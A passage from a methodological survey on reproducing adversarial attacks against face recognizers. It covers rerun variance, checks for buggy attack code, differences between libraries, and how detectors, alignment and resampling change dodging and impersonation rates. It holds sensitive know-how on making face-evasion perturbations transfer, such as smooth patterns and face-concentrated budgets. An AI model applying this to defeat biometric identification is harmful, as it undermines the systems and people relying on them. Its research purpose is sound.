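MI-FGSM and similar attacks can turn such an error into a visible change because they use only the sign of the gradient. If a pixel's gradient is +0.00000001 on one machine and −0.00000001 on the other, the first machine raises the pixel by a full step and the second lowers it by the same amount. With a budget of 16/255 spread evenly over 50 steps, this leaves the two versions of the pixel 0.64 brightness levels apart. Each machine then computes its next gradient from a slightly different image, so more signs disagree, and momentum carries the differences into later steps. After 50 steps, the images may differ enough that a borderline photograph passes the threshold on one machine but not on the other. Parlayıcı and colleagues offer this explanation for the 6.3 points, but they did not test it separately. DiffAM reaches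 a similar result for a different reason. It retrains part of a diffusion model, and small errors can build up over the updates.

According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), software settings that force a fixed order of operations make training repeatable within one GPU design but not across designs. The paper also reports that models trained on different designs can have similar accuracy but give very different individual predictions.

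Independent measurements exist for other kinds of image recognition, though these vary the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) rather than the machine. White-box attacks seem very stable. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021), four runs against each of four defended classifiers differed by at most 0.02 points. Attacks that must carry over to an unseen model can vary more. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains an image generator on one classifier and tests it on others. Across seeds, the accuracy left after the attack ranged from 57.4% to 62.0% on aircraft photographs, but only from 90.0% to 90.5% on house numbers.

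Success rates averaged over several models vary less between reruns than rates on a single model. For an attack that queries the target model directly, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a standard deviation over three seeds of up to 1.2 points on any single model and 0.3 points on the average over eleven models.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) provide the closest independent evidence on hardware in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. They studied networks that classify items in a graph, keeping the attacked inputs fixed and letting only the order of additions vary during scoring. Average accuracy barely changed in ordinary repeated runs, but it fell by up to 4.6% when they deliberately ran other work on the GPU to disturb the order. Only inputs close to the decision boundary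 changed class. This suggests that scoring usually adds little variation, and that most of the 6.3 points arose while the attack was generating its images. The 6.3-point figure still comes from only one team and one pair of software setups.

### When a gap deserves a search for causes

A workable rule is to look for a cause when the whole 95% interval for the gap lies farther from zero than the rerun spread. The team should set this rule before seeing the results and apply it to each recognizer separately. The spread should come from at least three runs of the team's own code, preferably on more than one machine. Without such runs, 6 points is a reasonable provisional allowance for rerun variation when comparing with a published figure, because the original software setup is usually unknown.

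By this rule, the DiffAM gap clearly justifies a search, since the end of its interval nearest zero is about 35 points. The AMT-GAN gaps on IR152, IRSE50 and FaceNet also justify one, since the same ends of their intervals are about 19, 20 and 9 points. The invented 5-point gap does not, even with 1,000 photographs on each side.

A gap that fails the rule does not show that the two runs match. If the published rate is near 50% on 1,000 photographs, a rerun on 100 would need a gap of about 16 points to pass, and a rerun on 1,000 would need about 10. Rates near 0% or 100% also leave little room for a gap. If a smaller difference matters, the team needs more photographs or the original attacked files.

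The 6-point allowance no longer applies when the evaluators use the original files, because nobody has to generate the images again. Rounding may still change the result for a few photographs whose similarity is almost exactly at the threshold. Any other disagreement between the evaluators is worth investigating, even if the two overall rates are identical.

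## Testing the attack code for errors

When a rerun gives a low success rate, the attack code may be broken, or a correct attack may transfer poorly to the target model. The rate alone cannot distinguish the two. For example, the attack computed on IR152 had a success rate of only 5.2% on MobileFace, but it was evidently working, since it succeeded every time on IR152.

Rewriting an attack can introduce errors. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform, included rewritten versions of many published attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of MI-FGSM, had a success rate of 30.4% in DEEPSEC's results but 66% when Carlini rewrote it and ran it on the same model. Chance does not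 explain the gap, because 16 runs of the DEEPSEC version averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Using the official code for another attack, JSMA, raised its success rate from 76% to 95%.

The checks below are in the order to run them, because the later ones rely on parts that the earlier ones have tested.

### Running the original code first

The first run should use the authors' released code, unedited, with their photographs and model files. If the success rate matches the published one, the files and software environment work, and any later shortfall comes from something the team changed. If it doesn't match, rewriting the attack would only add another possible cause of the mismatch. This run catches missing model files, wrong photographs and incompatible library versions, but not errors in the original code, because it repeats them.

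A team that then writes its own version can compare it with the existing code on a handful of photographs, checking the network's input, the embedding, the first gradient and the image after one step, in that order. The first of these to differ shows where to look for the error. The final images are a poor test because rounding can make two correct versions produce different images after 50 steps. Carlini considers comparison with existing code critical after any rewrite, and notes that correct open-source versions of all five DEEPSEC methods were already available. For an attack with no released code, such as Adv-CPG, a team has only the controls described below.

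### Controls on the recognizer and the attack

On unaltered faces, the recognizer should accept nearly all same-person pairs and reject nearly all different-person pairs from a labelled dataset such as LFW. If a dataset has no identity labels, a photograph and its mirror image can stand in for a same-person pair. On three modern recognizers, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured similarities of 0.92 to 0.94 between photographs and their mirror images, and average similarities of −0.02 to 0.05 between different people.

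This check catches a wrong or partly loaded model file and badly scaled pixels, but it can miss milder faults that a recognizer tolerates, such as swapped colours. Another useful test is to compute one photograph's embedding alone and then as part of a batch. If the two embeddings differ by more than rounding error, the network may still be in training mode, in which some layers use averages over the batch.

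*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar check into its benchmark of attacks on object classifiers. The benchmark uses 5,000 images that every target model classifies correctly, and it prepares each model's input exactly as that model's official code does.

Attack code needs testing even when its success rate is high. When a dodging test compares a photograph with its own original, the similarity starts at 1 on any network, even one that cannot tell people apart. Parlayıcı and colleagues describe a demonstration of their measurement code in which the dodging rate reaches 100% on synthetic photographs with untrained networks.

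The next control computes the attack on the surrogate network and scores it on the same network, with a large perturbation limit. Success should be close to 100%. With no limit, a successful impersonation must exist, because the attack could replace the whole photograph with one of the target identity. Carlini notes that even a limit of half the pixel range is enough to turn any image solid grey.

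A low rate here points to a fault in the attack, such as steps in the wrong direction, a gradient that never reaches the pixels, or too few steps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six automatic tests for finding the cause. Four of them are useful at this point:

- The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it.
- The loss (the quantity the attack is trying to reduce) changes by at least 10% on average when they add tiny random changes to the image, so the gradient is a poor guide.
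- The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss, so the attack stopped too early.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The third test matters in practice. One published defence left a classifier 48% accurate under a 10-step attack but 0% accurate under a 100-step attack. Another of the six tests flags images that fool the surrogate but not the target. Such images are ordinary in a leave-one-out test on face recognizers, so they should not count as a sign of broken code.

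Code that passes this control can still contain errors. If the attack and the evaluator both swap the colour channels, the attack still succeeds against the wrongly prepared input. The control also does not detect faults that affect only transfer to other models. Dong and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on the surrogate with or without momentum, so a reimplementation that left momentum out would pass.

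**A rising budget.** A larger budget should raise the success rate, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on 300 photographs at six budgets and averaged the leave-one-out results for the four usual recognizers:

| Budget (out of 255) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging rate | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |

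DEEPSEC's results fail this check. On images of handwritten digits, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 60% of its range succeeded less often than one limited to 20%.

A flat curve suggests that the budget setting never reaches the attack, or that the steps are too small. Ten steps of 1/255 cannot move a pixel by more than 10/255, whatever the budget. A budget that is wrong by a constant factor can go unnoticed because the curve still rises. The resulting error in the success rate may be large, since the rate above climbs by almost 9 points per brightness level between 12/255 and 16/255. For makeup attacks, which have no pixel budget, a team can instead vary the weight of similarity to the target identity in the training objective.

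The last control runs the whole pipeline, including saving and reloading, with the perturbation set to zero. When each photograph is compared with its own original, the dodging rate should be 0%. The impersonation rate should equal the rate for unaltered photographs, which is usually above zero. This control detects faults that create false successes, such as a reversed comparison with the threshold, files in the wrong order, or a reference photograph that was resized differently. It cannot detect a fault in the attack's calculations, because it bypasses them.

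In a study of JPEG compression, Parlayıcı and colleagues compressed unaltered photographs as a control. None counted as dodged, so compression did not add false successes. MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 55.9% at JPEG quality 100 to 28.7% at quality 30, which shows that compression weakened the attack.

### What carries over from the 2019 checklist

Several of these ideas come from research on defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. The paper combines general principles with a checklist of common mistakes. Its advice is for people testing their own defences, so only part of it applies to a reproduced attack.

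The advice to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities applies directly to face recognition. It means recording whether the attack is dodging or impersonation, which models the attacker can inspect, and how much each pixel may change. The test with an unlimited budget also applies, as does the warning that papers disagree on whether an input must be classified correctly before the attack.

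Reproducing a published success rate requires the same attack that produced it. The advice to adapt and tune an attack until it is as strong as possible is meant for evaluating defenses. For example, Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises running iterative attacks for at least 1,000 steps. If the original attack used 50, a 1,000-step run is useful for diagnosis, but its success rate belongs in a separate column.

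Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to try as hard as they can to disprove their own results. A reproduced success rate needs this scrutiny as much when it matches the published rate as when it doesn't.

### Faults that produce no error message

The faults below usually let the program run to the end. The symptoms are typical ones, and a particular recognizer may behave differently.

| Fault | Common cause | Symptom |
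|---|---|---|
| Colour-channel order | One library loads red first, another blue | Slightly lower accuracy on unaltered faces; good results on the surrogate but poor transfer |
| Pixel range | The network expects −1 to 1 and receives 0 to 255 | Different people get very similar embeddings |
| Normalisation | The code uses averages from another dataset | Rates shift when one particular recognizer is involved |
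| Budget units | The code applies the budget to rescaled pixels | The largest pixel change is half or twice the stated budget |
| Rounding on saving | The code drops decimals or writes JPEG files | The rate changes when the evaluator reloads the saved files |
| File order | "10.png" sorts before "2.png" | Very large average pixel changes; dodging near 99% with no perturbation |

The 99% in the last row follows from the threshold. If every photograph is compared with a stranger's and the false accept rate is 1%, about 99% of the pairs fall below the threshold and count as dodged. Parlayıcı and colleagues made a file-order mistake of their own while rerunning DiffAM. They measured an average pixel change of 60/255, which dropped to about 17/255 or 18/255 once they paired the files correctly.

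A mistake in budget units can look like poor transfer. Many recognizers take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1. If the code applies a budget of 16/255 on that wider scale, each pixel can change by only 8 brightness levels instead of 16. In the MI-FGSM results above, the dodging rate is 59.6% with a budget of 16 levels and 3.2% with a budget of 8. Subtracting the original photograph from the attacked one reveals the mistake, because no pixel has changed by more than 8 levels.

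Normalisation faults are harder to spot. In their main MI-FGSM runs, Parlayıcı and colleagues normalised FaceNet's input with pixel statistics from ImageNet, a dataset of object photographs, whenever FaceNet was a surrogate. The dodging rate was 54.8% with this fault and apparently about 60% without it, though the two rates come from different numbers of photographs. A difference of that size could be mistaken for variation between reruns. But the fault had a larger effect on one of the paper's main findings. The share of MI-FGSM's success that disappears when the recognizer receives aligned faces was 56% with the fault and 36% without it.

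Testing the evaluator's copy of FaceNet would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the attack's copy. The check on unaltered faces should therefore be run twice, once with the evaluator's preprocessing and once with the attack's.

### Recovering the resizing method

The budget check that exposed the wrongly resized CelebA-HQ originals can also identify an unknown resizing method. Suppose the original team shrank each photograph $x$ with a method $R$ and then added a perturbation $\delta$. Someone who shrinks the same original with a method $Q$ and subtracts it from the attacked file gets

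$$\big(R(x) + \delta\big) - Q(x) = \delta + \big(R(x) - Q(x)\big)$$

If $Q$ is the right method, the bracket on the right is zero and no pixel exceeds the budget. If $Q$ is the wrong method, the difference between the two methods' outputs, which is largest at sharp edges, adds to the apparent change. For example, suppose the right method gives a pixel the value 120 and the attack raises it by 16 to 136. If the wrong method gives 95, the change appears to be 41.

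The audit takes four steps:

1. Shrink the unaltered originals with each candidate method.
2. Subtract each result from the matching attacked file.
3. Record the largest change to any pixel in each photograph.
4. Keep the method under which no photograph exceeds the budget.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tried six methods on two sets of their own files. The figures are the largest pixel changes, in brightness levels out of 255:

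| Resizing method | CelebA-HQ, budget 16 | LADN, budget 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 16 | 26 |
| Bicubic | 53 | 62 |
| Hamming | 55 | 88 |
| Box | 69 | 162 |
| Lanczos | 71 | 79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 177 | 189 |

None of the 600 files in either set exceeded the budget with bilinear resizing, but at least 598 of the 600 did with every other method. One team reports these figures, but anyone with the files can repeat the test with simple arithmetic.

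Replacing the bicubic originals changed the team's results by at most 0.0009 in cosine similarity. The change was small because each result was the difference between two scores that used the same reference photograph, so much of the error cancelled. A single dodging rate is not such a difference, so the error would not cancel in the same way.

The audit needs lossless image files, since JPEG compression can push pixels over the budget even when the resizing method is correct. It should also include implementations of the same method from different libraries. When shrinking an image, Pillow's bilinear method averages over more of the original pixels than OpenCV's default version does, so the two can produce different images.

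### Batch size and other hidden settings

Batch size, the number of photographs the program processes together, normally affects only speed and memory, but in some attacks it also affects the result. Parlayıcı and colleagues process photographs in batches of 16. Their own attack uses statistics from the whole batch to balance the parts of its objective and to choose which step's images to keep, so the final version of a photograph depends partly on the 15 others in its batch. Someone who processed one photograph at a time, perhaps because of limited memory, would be running a different attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues do not measure how much this would change the success rate.

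A rewrite of MI-FGSM can accidentally make the result for each photograph depend on the others in its batch. This happens if the code divides each photograph's gradient by the norm of the whole batch's gradient instead of its own, because the other photographs then affect how much weight each step's gradient gets in the momentum. A simple test is to attack the same few photographs singly and in a batch, then compare the images after two or three steps.

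The number of training photographs can also affect how long the attack trains. In the DiffAM release, reducing the photographs from 200 to 50 reduces the number of gradient steps, and the attack success rate against IRSE50 fell from 53% to 25%. It is worth searching the code for every use of a setting before reducing it to save time.

### The same attack in different libraries

Using a well-known library instead of rewriting an attack avoids some of these faults, but versions of the same attack can differ between libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward passes, which compute a network's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The tests show how much implementations can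 differ, but not what to expect on faces, because they were white-box attacks on object classifiers.

The benchmark ranks attacks by a measure called optimality, which compares each attack with the best result that any of them achieved. Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be the share of images that a classifier still gets right when attack $a$ may change them by up to $\epsilon$. The area under this curve is

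$$A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

and a smaller area means a stronger attack. The comparison is with an imaginary best attack, which for each image uses the smallest successful change found by any implementation. Its area is $A_*$, and $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which it fools the classifier on every image. If $\rho$ is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, then

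$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}$$

An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0%. The published ranking averages this score over several classifiers.

If four images are classified correctly before any attack, and the smallest successful changes to them are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, then $\epsilon_0 = 4$ and $A_*$ is their average, 2.5. Another attack needs 2, 3 and 4 units for the first three images and fails on the last, which counts as 4. Its area is 3.25, so its optimality is (4 − 3.25)/(4 − 2.5), or 50%. Its success rate at a budget of 4 would be 75%.

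The original code for APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, had an optimality of 90.9% on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 when the budget limited the sum of all pixel changes. The version in the ART library had an optimality of 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one. The extra starts use up queries at each budget, so the search for the smallest successful change runs out of queries before it reaches the smaller budgets.

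The low score therefore comes from a default setting poorly suited to the query limit, and the attack's formula may be correct. With no limit on the size of the change, the ART version still fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of images. A team that measured success at only one generous size limit might see almost no difference between the two versions.

A reimplementation of an attack can be stronger than the original code. On ImageNet, with a cap on the change to any one pixel, the original APGD code had an optimality of 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library had 97%. The two use different loss functions by default. A reproduction should use the version and settings that produced the published number, even if another version is stronger.

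### Returning the last step instead of the best

An iterative attack sometimes produces its best image before the last step. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6) returned the image from the last step even when it failed and an earlier one had succeeded. When they repeated the published evaluation of one defended classifier, this happened on 23% of the images.

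That classifier's defence made the gradients very noisy. The same test found no such cases on an undefended classifier or on one trained to resist attacks. The flaw may therefore matter little for ordinary face recognizers, whose loss usually falls more steadily, but none of these studies measured it on faces.

The problem seems to have persisted after the original report. In 2024, Cinà and colleagues wrote that many implementations typically return only the last image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still describes keeping the best image as an improvement over many existing libraries, but it summarises the earlier benchmark, and neither paper lists the versions that have fixed the flaw. The safest course is to test the installed version by saving the image from every step and counting the photographs for which the attack succeeded on the surrogate at an earlier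 step but failed at the last.

The usual remedy is to keep the best image, which in a transfer test must be chosen by its score on the surrogate models. If the code scores the images from all 50 steps on the target model and keeps any that succeeds, the attacker gets 50 attempts and access to the target's answers, which will inflate the success rate.

Stopping at the first success on the surrogate can cause the opposite error, because further steps might have produced a change that transfers better. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack, a popular bundle of attacks, returns the unaltered image when it fails on the model it is attacking. In a transfer test, this discards altered images that might have fooled the target model.

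## Matching how photographs are prepared for the recognizer

A front end converts each image file into a small image before the recognizer reads it. Two front ends can produce quite different small images from the same file, so an attack may work with one and fail with the other, even if the attack code produced the right files.

Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 FFHQ photographs and prepared the resulting files for the recognizer in two ways. The dodging rate was 54.8% when they resized the whole photograph and 24.4% when they aligned the face. A team that reproduced every file exactly could therefore report less than half the original rate if it aligned the faces and the original study had resized the whole photographs.

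### From 256 pixels to 112

Suppose a photograph is 256 pixels wide and the recognizer takes images 112 pixels wide. Whole-image resizing shrinks everything, including the hair and background. A box crop cuts out the detector's rectangle and resizes that, so a tilted face stays tilted and its size depends on how tightly the detector draws the box. Alignment moves the eyes, nose and mouth to fixed positions. *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations* (2023) describes the same difference between two common tools. One moves the facial landmarks to fixed positions before cropping, and the other crops around them wherever they are.

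Recognizers in actual use normally align the face before computing its embedding, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists alignment as a standard stage after detection. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) computed their dodging attack through detection, alignment and resizing to 112 pixels. They considered this necessary because photographs often show much more than a face, or a face at an angle the recognizer can't use. Most later evaluations left alignment out. Reproducing a published rate requires preparing photographs as the original evaluation did, even if that was unrealistic, while predicting how the attack would fare in practice requires alignment.

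The front ends also differ in which pixels they read. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, gives the usual rule. If $s$ is the output size divided by the input size, output pixel $n$ (counting from 0) takes its value from position

$$G(n) = \frac{n}{s} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

in the photograph. Reducing 256 pixels to 112 makes $1/s$ about 2.29, so the resize reads at positions 0.64, 2.93, 5.21 and so on. On FFHQ, the aligned crop covers a region about 199 pixels wide, and its readings are 1.78 pixels apart. The face comes out 1.28 times larger in each direction. If the crop is centred and upright, its first three readings are at 28.9, 30.7 and 32.4, while the nearest whole-image readings are at 28.1, 30.4 and 32.6.

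A position such as 2.93 lies between two pixels, and simple bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the two nearest pixels along each axis. Because the sampled positions are more than two pixels apart, the resize skips 32 of the 256 columns and 32 of the 256 rows, which contain 23% of the pixels. An attack computed only through this resize gets no gradient for the skipped pixels and leaves them unchanged. Antialiasing avoids the gaps by averaging over more pixels. According to *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), the Pillow library antialiases consistently. PyTorch's interpolate function, which several of the surveyed attack repositories use, antialiases only if the user turns it on.

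### Changing the face detector

Croft and colleagues measured how much the face detector's box affects an attack's success. They took 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, ten each of 300 people, and ran three attacks: LowKey, TIP-IM and the momentum attack. They computed each attack using the box from one of seven detectors, then scored the results using the box from each of the seven. They used the same ArcFace network to compute and score every attack, so any loss of success had to come from how the photographs were prepared. They set a separate threshold for each detector, at a false accept rate of 5%.

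Their results table has detectors on both axes. The rows give the detector used to compute the attack, and the columns give the one the recognizer used for scoring. The caption states this, and a later table confirms it by repeating the MTCNN row for attacks computed with MTCNN. Swapping the axes would be a serious mistake. LowKey images computed with Centerface and scored with OpenCV succeed 22% of the time, while the reverse combination succeeds 92% of the time. The success rates for LowKey with five of the detectors are:

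| Attack's detector | Scored with MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | Centerface | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% | 48% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 93% | 100% |

All three attacks succeed at least 99% of the time when the attack and the recognizer use the same detector. Success falls most, by 78 points, when LowKey uses Centerface or MediaPipe and the recognizer uses OpenCV.

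The crop may not explain all of that fall. When LowKey uses MTCNN, the average similarity between attacked images and their originals is 0.39 with OpenCV boxes and 0.56 with Dlib boxes. Lower similarity should make dodging easier, yet the success rate is 66% with OpenCV and 96% with Dlib. The OpenCV threshold is presumably much lower, so each column reflects the recognizer's threshold as well as the mismatch between boxes. Croft and colleagues also report that, for attacks computed with Centerface, the overlap between boxes explained only about 15% of the variation in the loss of attack strength.

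Running the same detector on a different version of the photograph can also change the results. In the main experiment, the team found each face in the unaltered photograph and reused that box for the attacked one. When they ran MTCNN again on the attacked photographs, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. That small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, which weakened the attack. A protocol record should note which version of the photograph the detector ran on.

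The choice of interpolation method had little effect. Croft and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation, all with MTCNN boxes, and report no change in success rates. Their similarity scores contain one exception, which they do not discuss. When the momentum attack was computed through nearest-neighbour resizing, the average similarity was 0.87 when scored with nearest-neighbour resizing and 0.99 when scored with the other three methods. When the attack was computed through any of those three, it brought the similarity below zero. The nearest-neighbour version barely worked even when scored with the same resizing method, so the fault probably lies in how the attack was computed.

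### Breaking the loss into steps

Croft and colleagues used photographs that were already aligned and did not test alignment itself. Parlayıcı and colleagues did, by moving from the whole-image front end to the aligned one in four steps on 300 photographs:

1. Crop: confine the attack to the area that the aligned crop covers, but still resize the whole image.
2. Resampling: read the face at the aligned crop's scale and positions.
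3. Rotation: turn the face upright.
4. Landmark shift: locate the landmarks on the attacked photograph instead of the original.

They recalibrated the threshold after each step and tested three attacks: MI-FGSM, their own attack, and a version of their own attack with the same budget for every pixel. The changes in the dodging rate, in percentage points, were:

| Step | MI-FGSM | Own attack, equal budget | Own attack |
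|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | −4.7 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Resampling | −26.6 | −17.8 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Landmark shift | +1.8 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −17.3 | −6.6 |

Resampling, rather than the first step, causes most of the loss in attack success, even though the aligned crop discards 39% of the photograph. The last step helps the attacks slightly because the perturbation moves the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels, which leaves the face a little out of position and harder to recognize.

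These figures depend on the order of the steps, as Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and an attacked photograph has a similarity of 0.24, so it counts as dodged. If cropping and resampling each add 0.04, the first change raises the similarity to 0.28, which still counts as dodged, and the second raises it to 0.32, which counts as a match. The change in outcome is then attributed entirely to whichever step comes second.

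In the paper's breakdown, rotation follows resampling and lowers MI-FGSM's success rate by only 1.5 points. In a separate test in the paper, rotating the sampling positions by one degree and changing nothing else reduced the rate by 31.5 to 36.0 points on three of the four recognizers. Rotation appears harmless in the breakdown because resampling has already caused the same loss.

### Sampling positions and scale

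Resampling changes both where the front end reads the photograph and how large the face becomes. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the two separately.

To test position, they kept the whole-image resize and moved every reading by half an output pixel, or 1.14 pixels of the photograph. A simplified example shows why such a small move could matter. Suppose an attack changes the pixels behind each output pixel by 16 brightness levels, alternately up and down, and leaves the skipped pixels alone. Along one row, with simple bilinear resizing, the recognizer receives these changes:

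| Output pixel | Original position | Change received | Position after the shift | Change received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | +16 | 1.79 | −9.1 |
| Second | 2.93 | −16 | 4.07 | +1.1 |
| Third | 5.21 | +16 | 6.36 | +4.6 |

After the shift, the first change has the wrong sign. The second is almost zero because the front end now mostly reads a pixel that the attack did not alter. A person would see no difference between the two small images.

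The measured effect on MI-FGSM was large. These are its dodging rates on 200 photographs:

| Recognizer | No shift | Quarter-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |

The half-pixel shift cost the team's own attack at most 3.5 points on any recognizer.

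Alignment reduces attack success less on FaceNet because FaceNet takes 160-pixel images, while the three surrogates in that test take 112-pixel images, so the attack was never tuned to FaceNet's sampling positions. When the team forced FaceNet to use the 112-pixel positions, MI-FGSM's loss from alignment rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between networks in whole-image tests therefore comes from the surrogate and target sampling the same positions.

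To test the effect of scale, they varied the size of the face in aligned crops. At a ratio of 1.00 the face is as large as in the whole-image resize, and at 1.28 it is as large as in an ordinary aligned crop of an FFHQ photograph. On IR152, the team's own attack had a dodging rate of 96.7% with whole images. With aligned crops, the rate was 95.3% at a ratio of 1.00, 91.3% at 1.09, 71.0% at 1.28 and 52.3% at 1.47. MI-FGSM, by contrast, had already become weak at 1.00, and enlarging the face made little further difference.

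The likely reason is that MI-FGSM's perturbation varies sharply from one pixel to the next, while that of the team's own attack is mostly smooth. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made MI-FGSM compute a coarser pattern of 128 by 128 pixels and enlarge it to fit the photograph, its average loss from the half-pixel shift fell from 30.0 to 4.5 points. With a 64 by 64 pattern, the loss was 1.2 points. The loss from alignment fell from 18.6 to about 7.5 points and stayed there, because a change of scale still weakens smooth patterns.

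Where the perturbation lies also matters. Concentrating MI-FGSM's budget on the face while keeping the average the same reduced the loss caused by alignment from 21.7 to 6.9 points. However, this also raised the maximum change at some pixels from 16/255 to 32/255, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

These tests all come from one team, but an experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues provides some independent support. They blurred photographs slightly before recognition, which defeated attacks unless the blur had been included when computing them. They were not studying alignment, but their result fits the idea that fine perturbations depend on exactly how the photograph is prepared.

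### Where the simple account fails

Alignment can also raise a success rate. TIP-IM computes its changes on an aligned 112-pixel crop and pastes them back into the photograph. Before running the test, Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded their prediction that TIP-IM would therefore do worse on whole images. Its dodging rate was 17.8% with whole-image resizing and 42.9% with alignment, and alignment raised the rate on all four recognizers.

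A correct copy of TIP-IM could therefore look broken if a team scored it with code written for a later attack. Rankings can also change. In a comparable run, MI-FGSM scored 60.2% on whole images, far ahead of TIP-IM, but 38.3% on aligned faces, slightly behind it. TIP-IM also had a smaller perturbation budget, 12/255 against 16/255. The team's version of TIP-IM uses different target identities and a different number of surrogate models from the published one, so its rates are not comparable with those in the TIP-IM paper.

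Detector boxes produced a surprise. Parlayıcı and colleagues had expected them to fall between whole images and aligned faces, since a box crops the photograph but does not put the face at a standard size. They scored one set of 300 MI-FGSM images through eight front ends, using three newer recognizers that had played no part in computing the attack. Each combination had its own threshold. The dodging rates were:

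| Front end | ResNet-50 | MobileFaceNet | ResNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 41.3% | 74.7% | 46.3% |
| Detector's box | 3.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, 112 pixels | 3.0% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Aligned, 128 pixels | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.3% |
| Aligned, 160 pixels | 3.7% | 20.3% | 6.7% |
| Aligned, crop 11% wider | 6.3% | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| InsightFace library, whole image | 41.3% | 74.7% | 46.3% |
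| InsightFace library, full pipeline | 3.7% | 20.0% | 5.7% |

The box crop was harsher than any form of alignment on MobileFaceNet, but its rates on the other two recognizers were within the aligned range. A team therefore can't treat a box crop as a mild version of alignment, or estimate its effect by averaging the results from the other two recognizers.

The last row shows that an error in the team's alignment code does not explain the loss. InsightFace, a widely used face recognition library, gave rates within 0.7 points of the team's 112-pixel version using its own detector, alignment and network. The exact form of alignment mattered little. The attack weakened because the photographs were no longer prepared with the whole-image resize used to compute it.

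The headline loss for MI-FGSM is less secure, because the normalisation fault described earlier raised it from 36% to 56% of the attack's success. The losses on each recognizer, in percentage points, suggest why:

| Target | Faulty surrogate preprocessing | Proper preprocessing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 9.1 |
| IRSE50 | 39.7 | 27.0 | 12.7 |
| MobileFace | 26.0 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
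| FaceNet | 2.7 | 6.7 | −4.0 |

When IR152, IRSE50 or MobileFace is the target, FaceNet is one of the surrogates. The fault makes FaceNet less useful, so the attack relies more on the other two surrogates, which share the target's sampling positions. When FaceNet is the target, it is not a surrogate, so the fault cannot apply. The 4-point difference in the last row must come from something else, such as the smaller number of photographs in the second run.

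The MI-FGSM total in the stepwise breakdown, 30.9 points, matches the faulty run, so the 26.6 points attributed to resampling are probably too high. With proper preprocessing, a half-pixel shift in sampling position still lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 31.0 points on average, compared with about 41 in the table of shifts above.

All these losses are for dodging attacks. For impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues tested AMT-GAN and DiffAM, and a half-pixel shift lowered the success rate by only 2.0 points for AMT-GAN and 1.2 for DiffAM. Neither attack showed a clear loss from alignment once each front end had its own threshold.

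### Reconciling the two papers

The two papers seem to disagree about detectors. Croft and colleagues found falls of up to 78 points, but when Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace, MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned faces rose only from 24.4% to 25.2%. They argue that alignment removes most of the difference because it moves the landmarks to the same positions whichever detector found them.

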